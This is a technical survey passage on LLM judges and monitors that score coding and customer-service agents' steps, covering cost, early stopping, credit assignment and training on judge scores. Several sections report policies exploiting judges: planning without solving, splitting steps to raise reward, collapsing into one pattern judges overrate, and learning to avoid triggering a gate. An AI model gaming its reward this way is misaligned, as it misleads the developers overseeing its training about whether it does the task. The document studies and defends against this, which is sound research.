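Most steps barely change the chance of success, so a developer can save money by judging only those that might change it substantially, though it is difficult to identify these steps cheaply.

In *SWE-VERIFIER* (October 2026), Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues trained a 4B model to score each action that a coding agent proposes, before the agent carries it out. If the score is above a threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, the same model scores them all, and the agent executes the highest-scoring one. The system therefore spends extra compute only when the first score is too low.

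The training data came from 500 successful trajectories by strong models. At each step, five actions were sampled from weaker and stronger models. After near-duplicates were removed, each remaining action was run to see its immediate result, and GPT-5.6 scored the actions. This gave 30,000 labels from 6,000 steps. The labels rate progress and do not measure step value.

The table gives results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to running the agent alone.

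| What the system checks | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | MiniMax-M2.7: cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Three finished attempts, policy as judge | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, policy as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained 4B judge | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained 4B judge | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
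| Selected steps, SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

SWE-Verifier called for alternatives on 3.4% of MiniMax's steps and 3.6% of DeepSeek's, which is one or two steps per attempt. It solved eight or nine more tasks out of 500 with each policy, at a small extra cost. These gains are not much larger than the variation between runs, which is about one point. The untrained gate achieved most of the gain on MiniMax but checked 12.6% of steps, so training mainly reduced the number of steps checked. The DeepSeek result is the cleaner test, because the researchers tuned the thresholds for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 tasks and used a common threshold for DeepSeek.

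The costs leave out the 4B model itself, which scores every proposed action. Zou and colleagues treat it as free because it runs locally. For the rest, they give a formula. Let x and y be the input and output costs of an ordinary attempt, c the share of steps checked, n the number of candidate actions, α the price of cached input relative to normal input, β the judge's output cost relative to the policy's, and z the fraction by which better decisions shorten the attempt. Then

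cost ≈ (1 − z) × [ x(1 + αc(n − 1)) + y(1 + c(n − 1)) + c(x + βy) ] + cost of the gate

Suppose input makes up 80% of the bill, with α = 0.2, β = 2 and three candidates. If we ignore the gate, checking every step multiplies the cost by 2.92, so attempts would have to be 66% shorter to break even. Checking 5% of steps multiplies the cost by 1.10, so attempts would have to be 9% shorter. The largest reduction Zou and colleagues observed was 19%.

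Checking more steps can also lower the success rate. On the 202-task subset, the agent solved 72.3% of tasks when a version of the trained judge checked 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it checked all of them, which is below the 68.5% the agent solved alone. The researchers suggest this happens because the judge learned from clearly different actions, whereas the actions one policy proposes for the same step often differ only slightly.

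A fixed schedule is a poor way to choose which steps to judge. In a preliminary test with MiniMax as its own judge, it solved 75.0% of tasks when it checked every fifth step and 76.6% when it checked only the closing phase of each attempt, which covered 4% of steps. Each figure comes from a single run. Checking every fifth step would also miss the coding agent's step 12 four times out of five.

### Passing doubtful steps to a larger judge

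In a cascade, a cheap judge scores everything and passes doubtful cases to an expensive one. Zou and colleagues tested this by keeping their small model as the gate and having MiniMax choose among the alternatives. This solved 73.3% of the 202 tasks, compared with 72.0% when the small model did both jobs, and raised the cost from 1.24 to 1.29 times the agent's own cost. At a higher threshold, the cascade cost no more than the small model alone, because MiniMax's choices led to shorter attempts. The two setups differed by only one to three solved tasks, so the evidence that the larger judge helps is weak.

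The large judge can't correct a mistake that the small judge confidently approves. If the small judge flags 60% of the steps that matter, the cascade finds at most 60% of them, however good the large judge is. The threshold for flagging a step should therefore be loose enough to send many harmless steps to the large judge.

Caching also limits how much a cascade saves. If the large judge in the 100-step example sees only every tenth step and the cache expires between calls, reading the ten prefixes costs $5.50, almost as much as the $6.20 for reading all 100 with a working cache. The cascade would still cut the large judge's output by 90%, so it saves money mainly when that judge writes at length.

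### Scores without generated text

A judge that outputs only probabilities generates no text to pay for and can answer many questions about a prompt in one pass, but it can't work through a problem before deciding. *Think Before You Act*, also published in October 2026, uses such a judge, Kev-27B, as a decision gate for agents that follow a company's rules.

The gate skips most steps and checks only calls that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and hand-offs, in which the agent gives up or transfers the customer to a person. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code that checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records. Kev-27B then reads the conversation and gives a probability for each answer. A "no" counts only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. When the gate flags a booking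 change, it sends the agent the reasons, and the agent can revise twice before its next proposal goes through unchecked.

The researchers tested several judges on 50 airline customer-service tasks, with three runs each. The cost covers only the judge, not the GPT-4.1 agent.

| Judge | How it answers | Cost per task | Success, GPT-4.1 agent | Success, Claude Haiku 4.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
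| None | | | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| Kev-0.8B | Probabilities only | $0.0003 | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Kev-27B | Probabilities only | $0.0017 | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Writes text | $0.0027 | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Writes text | $0.0040 | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Writes text, commercial API | $0.0156 | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Writes text, commercial API | $0.0231 | 67.3% | 66.0% |

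Across both agents, the Kev judges cost $0.0003 to $0.0017 per task, the open-weight judges $0.0020 to $0.0040 and the commercial ones $0.0127 to $0.0231. The cheapest judges look like good value because success rates were similar, although most of their price advantage over the commercial judges comes from comparing API prices with rented hardware that is never idle. Kev-27B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing those two gives a better estimate of what skipping the text saves, a bit more than a third.

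The judge may also account for only part of the improvement. In a single run with the GPT-4.1 agent, the code checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%, compared with 72% for the full gate and 57% for the judge's questions alone. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, flagging actions at random helped as much as the full gate, which suggests that the agent benefited just from reconsidering its actions. On telecom tasks, where the gate mainly stops the agent from giving up early, all eight agents improved, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

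Small judges were weakest on long inputs. *Think Before You Act* compares judges on 260 labelled airline actions. When the input was longer than about 8,000 tokens, Kev-27B caught 11 of 32 bad actions and Kev-9B caught 2. Kev-9B's AUROC was 0.70 on shorter inputs and 0.61 on these longer ones, while Kev-27B's rose from 0.75 to 0.85. A developer who wants to use a small judge on long trajectories should therefore test it on inputs of the same length, and may need to shorten the history.

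### Stopping an attempt early

A judge can also save the agent's compute by ending an attempt that is likely to fail. After step 12, the coding agent has a 15% chance of success and 28 steps left to run.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the separate judge with probes, simple classifiers that read the policy's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. At each of the first six rounds of a task, a probe estimates the chance of failure, and the system stops the attempt if the estimate is too high. Attempts that would succeed have to pass all six checks. If two checks each spare 98% of them, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how many of the same attempts both checks stop. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the thresholds jointly to keep a chosen share of successes overall.

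The experiments tested three small models on a crafting game and an online shopping task. The savings in generated tokens depended on how many successes the developer was willing to lose.

| Target share of successes kept | Tokens saved, best case | Tokens saved, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60.2% | 24.7% |
| 95% | 45.0% | 13.6% |

In the best case, keeping 90% of successes with 40% of the tokens cuts the tokens per success by more than half. A scorer that used only simple observable signals, such as error messages and token probabilities, saved less. In one setting it saved 9.9%, while the probe saved 41.6%. The tasks lasted at most 20 rounds and the models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the savings may differ for long coding tasks. Ruan and colleagues did not measure money or time. Probes need access to the policy's activations, which commercial APIs don't provide.

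*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) avoids that requirement by training a small monitor on text. Five fine-tuned 7B models read the last three steps at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and the system averages their failure scores. Each check takes one pass per model and generates no text. The labels come from final results and need no extra annotation, because every window of a failed attempt counts as an example of failure. This is crude, since it labels the coding agent's useful search at step 7 as a reason to stop.

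They compared this monitor with six commercial models prompted to judge the same three-step windows. For each setting, the table shows the monitor and the judge with the lowest cost per solved task. SWE-bench Pro has harder coding tasks than SWE-bench Verified.

| Tasks and agent | Who monitors | Change in cost per solved task | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
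| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.4% | 90.8% | 14.3% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10.3% | 97.5% | 3.0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29.0% | 83.2% | 23.6% |

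Stopping early pays off when

share of the agent's cost avoided > monitoring cost as a share of the agent's cost + share of successes lost

Claude Opus 5 predicted failure best on the Verified tasks, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.56 for StopLoss. Stopping runs early based on its predictions avoided 16% of the agent's cost, but its own calls cost 45% as much as the agent, and it wrongly stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. StopLoss costs about $0.0002 per check, while the judges cost between $0.002 and $0.08, mostly because they reasoned at length.

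Cost per solved task can make a bad policy look good. On the Pro tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss cut this cost by 24% but lost 40 of 144 successes. A developer who needs those bugs fixed would have to pay for new attempts. Claude Opus 5 might be the better monitor for Sonnet on the Pro tasks, since it cut the cost by 26.5%, kept 95.3% of successes and stopped 31.1% of failures.

Liang and colleagues set the threshold on other tasks, aiming to lose at most 5% of successes, but it lost 1.0% on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. They suspect that the loss on Pro was higher partly because its attempts are longer, and each extra check is another chance to stop a good attempt by mistake. If each of the 32 checks in a 100-step attempt independently had a 1% chance of stopping a good attempt, 28% of good attempts would be lost. The threshold therefore has to be set on attempts about as long as the ones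 the monitor will check.

### Savings for search and savings for training

During search, the judge must score an action before the agent commits to it, which rules out batching and a single call at the end. The judge can safely skip steps, because an unjudged action goes ahead anyway. Caching also works well, since all candidate actions at a step share a prefix. Selective judging, cascades and early stopping therefore suit search.

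Training usually works on finished trajectories, so the developer can batch the calls or score all the steps in a single call. But a single call shows the judge what happened after each step, so it is unsuitable when the reward should be a forecast, as in the myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues propose.

Skipping steps is riskier in training, because unjudged steps get no reward. At SWE-Verifier's rate, a 46-step attempt would have only one or two rewarded steps. A gate that picks only suspicious steps would also give the agent many penalties and little credit for good work, and the agent could learn to avoid triggering the gate. Choosing steps at random avoids this bias. If the judge scores each step with a 10% probability and the developer multiplies the scores by ten, the average reward is correct, but individual rewards are noisy. The coding agent's step 12 would get −5.5 one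 time in ten and zero otherwise.

Judging the value of a few prefixes loses less. If the judge estimates the coding agent's chances at the start and after steps 10, 20 and 30, and the tests determine the value after step 40, the changes are +0.10, −0.55, 0 and −0.15. They still add up to −0.60, so no credit is lost. The credit is less precise, though, because steps 11 to 20, including eight competent edits, share the penalty for step 12.

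Early stopping saves compute in training too, but a stopped attempt has no final result. Counting it as a failure would teach the agent to avoid whatever the monitor flags, even in attempts that would have succeeded. The developer can let a random sample of flagged attempts run to the end, which gives those attempts final results and shows how often the monitor is wrong as the agent changes.

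## Training an agent on the judge's scores

Once the judge has scored a batch of attempts, the training algorithm turns the scores into a credit for each step, which decides whether the step becomes more or less likely. The usual formula is

credit for step t = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward for step t and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The developer has to choose γ and decide which quantity to use as r.

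### Three ways to credit four steps

The table shows a hypothetical attempt by the coding agent that starts with a 0.60 chance of success. The last three columns give each step's credit when r is the step value and γ = 1, when r is the change in value and γ = 1, and when r is the change in value and γ = 0.

| Step | What the agent does | Step value | Change | Sum of values from here on | Sum of changes from here on | Own change only |
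|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the failing test | 0.70 | +0.10 | 3.20 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Splits a function in two | 0.60 | −0.10 | 2.50 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Fixes the half with the bug | 0.90 | +0.30 | 1.90 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 4 | Submits the patch, which passes | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Summing the step values rewards the agent for taking longer. This successful attempt gets a total of 3.20, but an attempt that spends nine steps at a value of 0.40 and then fails gets 3.60.

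Summing the changes in value (the advantages) removes the incentive to add redundant steps, because the changes add up to the last value minus the first. The total here is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40, and a redundant test run adds nothing. This method also tolerates some errors by the judge. The credit for a step is the last value minus the value before the step. The value before the step is the same whichever action the agent picks, so an error in it adds noise without favouring any action. This holds only if the last value is the real result. If the judge supplies the last value too, a failing patch rated 0.90 earns +0.30 instead of −0.60.

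The drawback is that credit is imprecise. In the failed 40-step attempt, the useful search at step 7 would get 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, and one could tell that such searches help only by averaging over many attempts. With γ = 0, the search gets +0.10 and the misreading at step 12 gets −0.55.

But with γ at 0, the agent has no reason to set up a later reward. Splitting the function gets −0.10, even if it made the fix at step 3 possible. This is the myopic half of MONA, and it blocks useful set-ups along with harmful ones. An accurate judge would preserve most of the useful ones, since a step that prepares a later success raises the value as soon as the agent takes it. An inaccurate judge does more harm than it would under summed changes, because its errors directly affect the credit for each step.

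### Reward formulas that failed

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier judge on PRM800K and used its scores to train three small models on mathematics. When they summed the scores, training collapsed almost at once, because the judge scored planning steps highly and the models learned to plan without solving the problem.

Their alternative to summing step scores uses only the worst score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7. Adding each step's score to those after it gives the flawed third step a credit of +0.1. The new rule gives the first three steps −0.6 and the last one 0. Models trained with this rule did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, using about 30% as many training steps.

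*ScalePRM* also reports that the policy exploited rewards averaged over steps. One formula combined the judge's verdict on the whole solution (60%) with the share of steps it marked correct (40%). The policy learned to split simple operations into many steps, which raised the share without improving the answers. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy put whole solutions into a single step. The best formula used the verdict on the whole solution but cancelled the credit for any step whose own label disagreed with it. Training with this formula gave an average of 44.0% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone, although it also needed a penalty on the number of steps.

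### Why a good test score is not enough

A judge's test set contains attempts from before the agent is trained on the judge's scores. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including work it overrates. As Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the judge increasingly has to score work unlike anything in its own training data.

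In a simple model, 60% of attempts are sound, and the judge accepts 95% of them. Another 38% have flaws that the judge usually detects, so it accepts 5% of them. The remaining 2% have a flaw that it never detects. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Sound attempts | Attempts the judge accepts | Attempts the judge gets right |
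|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 61% | 93% |
| 2 | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 70% | 97% | 66% |
| 100 | 15% | 99% | 14% |

The policy improves quickly and then gets worse, but the judge's acceptance rate never falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

### Training runs with each kind of judge

Small prompted judges do badly as rewards. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The judges wrote no reasoning and did not see the right answer. The table compares accuracy on 200 held-out problems with the share of those answers the judge accepted, before training and after 150 steps.

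| Source of the reward | Policy | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Known answers | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | |

In all twelve combinations of judge and policy, the average accuracy gain was at most 4 points. In a larger test on 500 problems, training with the known answers instead of the judges' scores improved the 1.5B policy by 5.4 points, so the smaller gains for that policy were due to the judges. The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even when trained with the known answers.

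Test accuracy was somewhat predictive, since judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training ended up accepting fewer additional wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). But even the 7B judge went from accepting 16–22% of wrong answers at first to accepting 47–54% by the end.

Judges that write critiques have done better, though the evidence is mixed. Of *ScalePRM*'s two 14B judges, the one that gives only step verdicts scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the one that also writes rationales trained the better policy. That policy averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 44.1% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge and 43.9% for one trained on known answers. These gaps are uncertain because some of the sets are small, with only 30 problems in each AIME set. Even with a fine-tuned judge, a policy could earn perfect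 rewards with test accuracy near zero before the researchers added strict format checks.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of judges with and without reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge for answers to general requests, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores, and trained policies on those judges for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference (100 is perfect) before policy training.

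| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement | Reference score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

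The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement with the reference, but training on their scores produced opposite results. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference more often than either successful judge, yet training on its scores still failed. Longer deliberation helped an 8B judge train better policies. The version that wrote about 980 tokens did best, followed by the one that wrote 200 and then the one that wrote about 43.

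When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policy with the highest reference scores had largely stopped doing what users asked and was repeating one pattern that the judges rated highly. The pattern appeared consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions several times did not solve the problem. On a separate benchmark of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8B policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

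These runs used different policies and tasks, and all the judges' rewards depended mainly on whole answers, so the results can't reliably rank step judges. They suggest that small prompted judges that don't deliberate are the easiest to exploit, and that judges that write or reason take longer to exploit. But a reasoning judge's failures may be harder to notice, because a policy that has learned to get undeserved high scores from it can also get them from other strong judges.

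### Mobile agents: three judges and a rule-based check

Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, August 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent. They used GRPO to train a 7B agent to operate Android apps, changing only the source of the reward. One version used a program that inspects the state of the phone. The others gave a prompted model 48 screenshots of the attempt and asked whether the agent had succeeded. Each source returned one pass or fail for the whole trajectory, with no step scores.

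The table gives each source's agreement with human labels and the success rate of the trained agent, as measured by the program.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
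| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Training on the more accurate judge's scores produced the better agent. The rule-based program's lead is probably overstated, because the same program supplied the reward and measured the result. GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.2 both as a judge and as a source of rewards, so a developer can't assume that the newer or larger model is better.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 passed an attempt, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen, so about one in five of the attempts Qwen rewarded had failed. That could explain why training on GPT-5.2's scores produced the better agent at the best checkpoint, but the two agents tied at the final checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. The reported compute also implies a single training run per reward, so repeating the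 runs could change the order of the closest results.

Accuracy agreed with training results for the mobile judges, but in the other study, judges that were about equally accurate gave opposite results. The two findings are compatible because the mobile judges differed more in accuracy, and training lasted only 300 steps, which may have been too short for the agent to find what the judges overrate.

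### Checking steps with a task oracle

In some tasks, a program can check each action, so no learned judge is needed. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) uses programs, called oracles, that can solve a puzzle from any position. An action gets +1 if it is among the best available according to the oracle, 0 if it is legal but not among the best, and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable.

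They tried this on three games. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the oracle searches for the shortest solutions and accepts every move that starts one. In Sudoku, it prioritizes correct entries in the most constrained cells. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in each cell from the visible clues, not the hidden board.

At each position, the agent proposes four actions and the oracle scores them. The game continues with one of the highest-scoring actions, and training compares each action's score with the average of the four, as GRPO does with whole attempts. Each action is credited only with its immediate score (γ = 0), but the oracle looks ahead when scoring, so the agent can still learn moves that help only later in the game.

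The table shows the share of games that a 4B model solved.

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Reward for the final result (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Step values from three rollouts (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Verifiable Process Rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The oracle playing by itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

Rollouts probably did badly partly because the untrained model almost never won. If nearly every continuation fails, the estimated value is zero after good and bad moves alike. The comparison isn't exact, since Yuan and colleagues did not match the total compute. The reported variation also comes from testing one trained model repeatedly, not from repeating the training.

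The reward does not measure step value. In Sokoban, a harmless detour and a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable both get 0, as long as both are legal. The reward's reliability still matters a great deal. Randomly swapping +1 and 0 for 20% of legal actions cut success in Sokoban from 28.4% to 14.6%, close to the result for rewarding only the final outcome. A judge that is wrong on one step in five could do more harm than random swaps, because its errors follow patterns that an agent can learn.

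No program can list the best next actions for the coding agent, so a developer would need a substitute. On customer-service tasks, Yuan and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to propose reference actions and rewarded an 8B agent for matching them. Success on held-out airline tasks rose from 26.1% to 46.4%, compared with 34.8% when training rewarded final results. On held-out retail tasks, it rose from 41.5% to 55.3%, compared with 43.4%. In telecom, which the agent had not trained on, it rose only from 20.2% to 22.5%. The method penalises good actions that DeepSeek didn't propose, and the researchers did not compare it with simply training the agent to imitate DeepSeek.

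### What to monitor during training

A judge that passed the tests described earlier still needs checking while the agent trains. These are the main warning signs:

- The judge's scores rise while an independent check stays flat or falls. The check should use held-out tasks with known results and run the agent as users would. Accuracy on the training samples can mislead. In one of Wang's runs, it rose by 23 points when the policy sampled randomly but by only 3.5, too little to distinguish from noise, when the policy always chose its most likely token.
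- The judge gets worse on the agent's latest attempts. The original test set can't reveal this, so someone has to label a fresh sample at regular intervals, including attempts with high scores.
- Scores for attempts at the same task become nearly identical. The scores then give GRPO almost nothing to compare, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a constant judge score adds no ranking information to a check that runs the result.
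- The number of steps drifts up or down, or more attempts end without a result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's step rewards kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing the final result.
- The reward suddenly climbs after a long period of slow progress. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, this happened after about 700 to 1,000 steps, when the policies had probably found what the judges overrate.
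- A person reading the highest-scoring attempts finds that they don't do the task. A second model can't replace this check if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

If these signs appear, the developer can reduce the judge's influence. In the video-editing study, cutting the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline, although the agent then scored only slightly higher than one trained on outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559). Cheng and colleagues got their best model by adding about 10% of rewards from checked final answers. For the coding agent, those rewards could come from tests it never sees. The developer should also save checkpoints throughout training, because the last one may not be the best, as with the mobile agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts.
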